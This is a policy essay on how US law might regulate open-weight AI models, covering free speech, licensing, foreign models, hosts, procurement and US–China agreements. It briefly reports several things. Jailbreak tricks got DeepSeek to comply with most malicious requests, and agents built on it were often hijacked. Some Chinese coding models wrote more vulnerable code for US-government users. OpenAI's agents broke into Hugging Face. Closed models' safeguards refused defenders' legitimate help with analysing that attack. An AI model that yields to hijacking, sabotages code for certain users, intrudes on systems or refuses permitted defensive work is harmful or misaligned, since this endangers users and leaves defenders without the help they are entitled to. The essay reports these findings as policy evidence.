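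The litigation over 3D-printed guns is the closest parallel to open weights. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for printing a plastic pistol, and the State Department told it to take them down, citing export rules for weapons. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let the company post the files while the case continued. The judges reasoned that a delay would harm the company only temporarily, but that files posted in the meantime would stay online forever. They did not decide whether the files were speech.

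The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. In 2020 the government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's rules, which include the exception for files that are ready to print. An appeals court allowed the transfer in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing it. The 2016 ruling gives the government a useful argument for keeping weights private during a lawsuit, but it does not support a permanent ban because it concerned only what should happen until the courts decided the case.

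### Whether weights are speech

Developers can argue that if code is speech, weights should be too. The court in Corley was willing to protect even object code, which few people can read. Researchers also publish weights to communicate results, so that others can check how a model works and build on it.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, defends constitutional protection for model outputs on two grounds. Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design a model's guardrails. Those choices shape the weights, so a developer could describe the weights as a record of its editorial decisions. But the right to receive a model's answers does not necessarily include a right to the weights, because people who can use the model through a hosted service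 can still get its answers.

Bernstein and Junger, however, relied on the fact that programmers read and write source code. Nobody reads or writes weights in this way, and people almost always download them in order to run them. During the encryption dispute, activists mocked the export rules by printing code on T-shirts. Muffett predicted the same for weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, which takes its title from a Lawfare article he dismisses as "poppycock". Kimi K3's weights are far too large to print on a shirt. Printed as letters and digits at 3,000 characters a page, the 1.56-terabyte file would fill about a billion pages.

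The arguments against treating all weights as speech seem stronger, but Corley suggests that this question may not decide a case. Even if weights are speech, a court would probably ask whether the government was restricting what a model does or what it expresses. A rule against models that can break into computer networks on their own mainly restricts what they do, while one against models that give certain political answers would restrict ideas and would almost certainly be struck down.

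Restricting a model for its biological knowledge would be harder to defend than restricting one for autonomous hacking, even if the biological danger were greater. A model might help someone make a pathogen solely by explaining things. The government would then be restricting the model because of the content of its answers, and courts usually demand a much stronger justification for that. Such a rule could still survive. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even about lawful activities.

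The First Amendment clearly protects research papers, whatever courts decide about weights. Export controls on weights would therefore not stop developers from publishing their methods, and a competitor with enough computing power could use those methods to train a similar model.

### Prior restraint and licensing safeguards

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking publication rather than punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Encode, the policy analyst Adam Thierer suggests that government oversight of model releases could violate the same principle against prior restraint.

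The best argument for letting courts block a release of weights in advance is that punishing the developer afterwards would do little to reduce the danger, since other people would still have the weights. A judge accepted similar reasoning in 1979, when he barred the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An order against one American developer could become pointless in the same way if another developer released an equally capable model.

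Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. The usual model is Freedman v. Maryland (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films. Under Freedman, a censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and bear the burden of proof, and the court must rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. The table compares these requirements with the June order and with a possible system for weights. The time periods in the last column are only examples.

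| Safeguard | Order of June 2026 | Possible licence for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Named two models but set no test for them to pass | Published limits on dangerous ability after hostile fine-tuning |
| Quick decision | Applied "until further notice" | Decision within 60 days of the developer's notice |
| Burden of proof on the government | Anthropic had to apply for a licence | Officials must show that the model exceeds a limit |
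| Prompt court ruling | No provision for automatic review | A judge sees the test results, including secret ones, and rules within 30 days |

Courts do not require all of these safeguards for every licence. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Supreme Court held that a park permit system did not need the Freedman procedures because the permits did not depend on what applicants wanted to say. A court might treat a licence for weights the same way if it saw the licence as regulating what the weights do. Vagle's approach would still be prudent, because a licensing system with the safeguards would be more likely to survive if a court decided that weights were speech.

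The safeguards would also protect developers from political retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic, and the two were in a separate legal dispute at the time. Only days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

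Film licensing is an imperfect model, because a film that opens by mistake can be withdrawn from cinemas. If a developer could publish weights automatically when officials missed a 60-day deadline, an administrative delay would allow a release that could not be reversed. A licensing law could instead let officials ask a judge for one short extension if they showed why testing was incomplete. This would keep the decision with a court and prevent officials from blocking a release by doing nothing.

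Assigning the burden of proof is similarly difficult because tests can miss dangerous abilities. Requiring the government to prove danger will let some dangerous models through, but requiring developers to prove safety could block nearly all powerful open models. If the law set its limits somewhat below the danger level, officials would have to prove only that a model had crossed a limit.

### Limits on foreign models

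Stopping an American developer from publishing its weights is legally different from stopping Americans from obtaining foreign ones. Export control covers what leaves the country or what foreigners receive inside it, so it gives the government no direct way to keep out a foreign model such as Kimi K3. The Harvard Law Review mentions a 2019 executive order aimed at imports of foreign technology, and the sanctions power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But that Act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and it is unclear whether weights count.

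The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot could not rely on the amendment for what it does in Beijing, though its American users might be able to. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. An American researcher could cite that case against a ban on downloading Chinese weights, provided a court accepted that weights carry information in the relevant sense.

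The government would cite TikTok v. Garland (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices relied mainly on the risk that China could collect data about American users. That reasoning applies to a chatbot hosted in China, but it is much weaker for open weights, because people can run them on their own machines without sending data to China.

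The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on local servers, or to a version improved by an American start-up. If the start-up published its version, the publisher would be American, and the government would face the same free-speech objections as if the model had been trained in California.

China may restrict some of these models itself. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on advanced AI technology, with thresholds that include 10²⁶ training operations and two trillion weights (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Kimi K3 exceeds the threshold for weights. The draft does not restrict access through websites and APIs, whereas the American order of June targeted that access. While China considers the final rules, it already requires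 exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, including licences to foreign users (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether posting weights online under a free licence counts as such a transfer.

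## Rules for hosts and users, and the effect of releases from other countries

After a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can still regulate the companies that store the file, run the model for customers or build products on it. These companies are easier to find than a person with a private copy, and they have more to lose if they break the rules. Most American proposals for this stage aim to keep companies and public agencies from depending on Chinese models, and would do little to stop criminals from using them. Chinese developers publish many of the most popular open models, so a country that restricts its own releases may change whose models people use without reducing what those models can do.

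| Who the rule covers | What it could require | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Removing a model, or demanding documentation | Anyone who has the file or gets it elsewhere |
| Companies that serve the model | Customer checks, filters, closing accounts | Anyone who runs the model independently |
| Companies that rent out machines | Customer checks | Owners of suitable hardware |
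| Companies that build on the model | Disclosure, testing, liability for harm | Companies that hide or don't know a model's origin |
| Public agencies and contractors | Using only permitted models | Everyone else |
| Individual users | Obeying laws against misuse | Anyone the police cannot identify or reach |

### Model repositories and missing documentation

A law could require Hugging Face to remove a model. This would matter most for the largest models, because their files are expensive to distribute. A thousand downloads of Kimi K3 total about 1.6 petabytes, and somebody has to pay for that bandwidth unless the downloaders share the load over BitTorrent. The site could also block exact copies by comparing the hash of each upload, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, with the hashes of the removed files. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned version would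 pass the check. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. An order to remove a popular Qwen model would have to specify what happens to the models derived from it.

A repository could instead require better documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page that describes a model, but only 75% included anything specific to safety and 21% had a policy on acceptable use. The researchers searched the cards for safety-related keywords, which shows whether a card mentions a subject but not whether the developer tested anything. More popular models were no better documented.

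Model cards rarely list, in a standard form, which other models supplied training data or feedback, so a company that builds on an open model can't tell where its refusals, habits or flaws came from. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would list a model's parents, any distillation, the source of its safety training and its behaviour under realistic misuse. The card would be more useful if it also reported the results of hostile fine-tuning. However, developers fill in the cards themselves, and one that distilled a closed model against its owner's terms has a reason to leave that out.

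Use policies may also be hard to enforce in court. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences of the 96 Qwen models in the sample don't mention it. Most of these models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights with no limits on use. A court might doubt that users had agreed to a policy they never saw. It might also find that copyright, which such licences rely on, does not protect weights. Chae and colleagues propose writing the policy into the licence and having platforms make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading. That would give honest companies clearer rules, but people who got the weights elsewhere could avoid the notice.

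### Cloud hosts

A company that runs an open model and sells its answers has most of the same controls as the owner of a closed model, and a law could require it to use them. A company that only rents out machines knows who is paying and for how many chips, but usually not which model the customer runs. Inspecting customers' machines to find out would remove the confidentiality that leads hospitals and banks to choose open weights.

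In June, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommended that the Commerce Department set best practices for security testing by cloud companies that deploy models from untrusted developers (CNAS, 2026). By September, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). It does not appear to have issued such an order by early December.

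Holding hosts liable for a model only because of where it was developed could backfire. If American hosts dropped Kimi K3, some customers would run it on rented machines, and others might send their data to Moonshot's own service in China. It would make more sense to hold hosts liable for failing to check customers or ignoring reports of abuse. Hosts can control both, and the same rule could cover American models.

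Moonshot has some control over large hosts because, as Sharma notes, Kimi K3's licence requires them to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. If the US imposed blocking sanctions on Moonshot, large American hosts probably could not lawfully sign such an agreement. Sanctions might therefore remove the model from the biggest American services even without a rule on hosting, but they would not stop private copies from working.

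### Three companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on why American companies use Chinese open models. Over seven months, the committees collected documents from three companies and received briefings, some of them classified, from those companies and from government agencies. The case details in the table come from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

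| Company | Chinese models in use | What it told the committees |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models on US servers, for customer support | They handle about 80,000 exchanges and summarise about 250,000 cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run | Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months |
| Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as the base of its Composer 2 model | It plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk" |

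The committees call these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so the cases don't show how common such use is. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer, so spending figures would miss their use. All three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren (2026) notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, but the committees did not work out the cost of running open models privately.

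The committees fear a repeat of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can rename one and build it into another product. But their own cases suggest that models are much easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing its embedded model would take six months, while Sharma writes that removing Chinese telecoms equipment is still unfinished after six years. Anysphere is already considering replacing its model, although its owner, SpaceX, has a commercial reason to switch because it develops the competing Grok models.

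A supplier also cannot switch off weights that a customer has downloaded. Sharma argues that users come to depend on the next release, and on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that go with a model family. A company whose supplier stopped publishing would keep its current model but gradually fall behind competitors with newer ones. This dependence develops slowly, and a rival supplier can end it by offering something better.

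The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss security risks in Chinese models. Uren finds this vague, since any AI system might have faults that are hard to detect. The Manhattan Institute cites more specific evidence from a 2025 evaluation by CAISI. When testers used common tricks to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Software agents built on DeepSeek's models were also, on average, 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those built on the American models. Open weights are not the cause of this weakness, since OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model.

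The consulting firm Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. There is no public evidence, however, that the Chinese state has planted a hidden flaw in a model. To guard against such flaws, DoorDash treats its models' outputs as untrusted and checks the hashes of model files. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since publication, but it cannot reveal a flaw that the developer put there.

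### The disclosure proposal

The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November Reuters story in The Straits Times. The aim is to discourage such use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Reuters' sources could not say whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

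Officials would have to decide how far back a company must trace a model's origin. Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese base model, so a bank whose programmers use Cursor might or might not have to disclose it. The Manhattan Institute reports that some of this year's largest American open models also have Chinese foundations. A model distilled from Qwen's answers would be even harder to classify, and its model card might not mention Qwen. A disclosure rule would therefore work much better if model cards recorded where models came from.

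Customers would also learn little about their own risk from disclosure. A notice that Airbnb uses Qwen leaves out that the model runs on American servers, which matters more for a guest's privacy than where its developer is based. A more useful notice would cover where the model runs, what data it receives and whether it can act without a person's approval. If the government mainly wants to find vulnerable systems, companies could keep a private inventory and show it to officials on request.

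### Public procurement

Governments have the most control over what they buy, and Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through public purchasing. The defence law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would create a public list of AI systems from foreign adversaries and bar federal agencies from using them. The bill makes exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

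The House committees want to go further. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that their 12 recommendations include banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work. The recommendations would also remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The two chairmen are Republicans and will lose their posts in January, but some of these ideas may survive because a Democratic senator supported the No Adversarial AI Act.

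Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings and Daniel Remler of CNAS suggested in July that procurement rules and published security findings would be more workable than a general ban. Procurement rules avoid most of the free-speech problem because the government is choosing its own tools. They can also change the wider market, since a contractor may find it easier to drop Chinese models everywhere than to keep them out of its government work. However, agencies first need to know which models they are using. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

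Procurement rules can make the government's own systems safer, but they don't stop attackers from using the same models. The House committees describe breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban on government use would not have affected that attacker. Computer-crime laws cover such an attack whichever model the attacker uses, but they help only if the police can identify and reach the attacker. A ban on possessing the weights would be harder to enforce, since officials would have to search private computers for a file that millions of people in other countries might hold lawfully.

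### How widely people use Chinese models

The figures below come from the Manhattan Institute, Uren and The Straits Times. OpenRouter is an American marketplace that sends developers' requests to many companies' models.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% Chinese open models, 36.5% American |
| OpenRouter, weekly tokens by April 2026 | More than 45% to Chinese developers' models |
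| OpenRouter, requests from the US in August 2026, by tokens | 60% to open models, most of them Chinese |
| OpenRouter, most popular models in October 2026 | The top three were Chinese |

These figures do not measure market share. A download does not show that anyone used the model, and one company may download the same file many times. OpenRouter leaves out models that companies run privately, so the House committees think its data could "drastically understate" Chinese models' use. But it also leaves out what customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it attracts developers who compare prices. Counting tokens gives more weight to cheap models, because people use them for bulk work. Airbnb told CNBC that its AI activity ran overwhelmingly on American models. Chinese open models are clearly important to American companies, but nobody has measured how important.

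### The displacement argument

Opponents of restrictions argue that if the US limits its own open releases, users will switch to Chinese models and attackers will lose nothing. Users plausibly would switch, since many already have. But they switched while American developers were free to publish, so the usage figures reflect price and quality rather than the effect of a restriction.

Blocking the release of a US model's weights would hinder attackers only if the model were better at hacking than the best foreign open model. Uren considers the open models from Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab worse than the Chinese ones. If the US blocked a model weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3, attackers could use GLM-5.3 instead. But if it blocked the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones, attackers would have to wait for a foreign developer to catch up at hacking, which has recently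 taken about four to seven months.

The availability of a foreign model therefore justifies releasing a similar American one only if the two are equally dangerous after someone modifies them to cause harm. A model that matches Kimi K3 on general tests may still be better at biology or run on much cheaper hardware. Chinese developers can cite American releases in the same way, and each new release then helps justify the next.

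### The industry letter of July 2026

The best-known defence of American open models is Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). Twenty-five companies and other organisations signed it at first, and more than 200 others joined later. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Instead of restrictions, they want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in shared training data and test methods.

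Most signatories would profit from such a policy. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* points out that Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run models. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish open models, Hugging Face distributes them, Microsoft and IBM sell cloud services, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that need cheap models. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla have less direct commercial interests but have long supported open-source software. Anthropic, which declined to sign, sells access to closed models, so its opposition also suits its business.

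The letter's best argument is that defenders need capable models of their own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the security team's requests for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Under the ban that the House committees propose, a federal security team would need an exception to do the same. But closed providers could also have solved the problem by giving vetted defenders less restricted access, so the episode supports giving defenders access more than it supports releasing weights to everyone.

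The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but such protections would come too late for weights that are already public. They favour rigorous testing but don't say what should happen if a test shows a model is too dangerous to publish. The letter's examples of finding and fixing software flaws also don't address Dario Amodei's concern about biological weapons, which he repeated in his reply.

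Other business groups have since joined the campaign. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models.

### What China requires of its own developers

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules also ban content such as calls to overthrow the state. Developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China are exempt, so the rules do not by themselves require a permit to post weights online. But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba also run chatbots in China, so they have to make models that comply.

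The effects of Chinese regulation can remain in the weights that foreigners download. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models, even when testers ran downloaded copies in English. The same models readily complied with malicious requests. The regulation therefore seems to have affected the models' answers about politics much more than whether they help with crime.

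China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee, but the export controls that China proposed in October could cover its largest open models, including Kimi K3. If China adopted and enforced them, its developers might keep their largest models private and continue to publish smaller ones. That would weaken the displacement argument, because a restriction on American models would keep more capability out of public hands. American companies that rely on Chinese models would also lose access to some newer versions.

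### Building American alternatives

The House committees' most constructive recommendation is a national programme for American open models. It would combine public computing power, shared testing, federal purchases and "lawful access" to leading closed models for training, so that American developers could distil the closed models with permission. Uren supports the idea but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it. The White House says it strongly supports open models, but its August list of 15 critical technologies does not include them, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

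Leading developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against distillation and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection to those that agree to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular.

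Upadhyay and colleagues would instead compel laboratories to publish small distilled versions of their flagship models. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the distilled version would have 14 billion to 140 billion weights. Many businesses could run such models cheaply, but their quality would vary widely, as it did among the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The laboratories would also probably challenge a mandate in court, whereas they could simply decline the antitrust trade.

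Under all three plans, an American model has to be good enough to draw users away from Chinese ones, but if it is better at everything, including hacking and biology, publishing it makes attackers more capable too. The Manhattan Institute accepts that only a narrow range of models is both competitive and safe enough to publish. Developers could widen that range by competing on price, reliability and resistance to hijacking, and by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. A plan that rewarded only high test scores would shorten the time defenders have before dangerous abilities become public.

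### An agreement with China

The US and China could agree to ban the publication of models above a certain level of danger. Such an agreement would be easier to verify than a limit on training, because publication is visible to everyone, while a government can hide a training run. Both governments also have a reason to want one, since criminals can use a published model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones. China's draft export controls suggest that it already has doubts about giving away its strongest models.

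An agreement between the two countries would be difficult because a single breach would be permanent. They would also need a common test, and each might worry that sharing one would reveal its own weaknesses. They could start with smaller steps, such as giving advance notice of major releases and allowing time for both governments to test the models first, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. Developers in France and elsewhere would eventually have to take part too.

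### Defences that work whoever publishes

Some defences protect people regardless of which model an attacker uses or where it came from. In computer security, the most important is installing updates faster. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install an update, and attackers need 20 days to turn the published fix into a working attack. The company is exposed for 10 days. If an AI model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. If the company also cuts its time to three days, it is exposed for only two.

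Governments can help by requiring manufacturers to support their products for longer and to make updates automatic. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Equipment that nobody can update quickly, such as old factory controls, needs to stay off the internet. CNAS also wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and the US cybersecurity agency to issue alerts, so defenders would learn sooner what a new model can do.

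In biology, someone who gets instructions from a model may still need to order synthetic DNA. The company that makes it can compare the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. This screening works equally well whether the customer used GLM-5.3, a closed model or a textbook. A customer can try to evade screening by splitting a sequence among several suppliers, choosing a supplier that does not screen or buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA. A good rule would therefore cover every supplier, let suppliers share information about suspicious orders and require screening software in the machines.

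Software that screens DNA orders also has to be updated as AI improves. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft used protein-design models to rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins, and found that screening tools missed many of the new versions. After the makers updated their software, it still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. Screening cannot stop someone who obtains a natural sample of a pathogen instead of ordering DNA, so hospitals and health agencies need to be able to detect outbreaks early and respond quickly.
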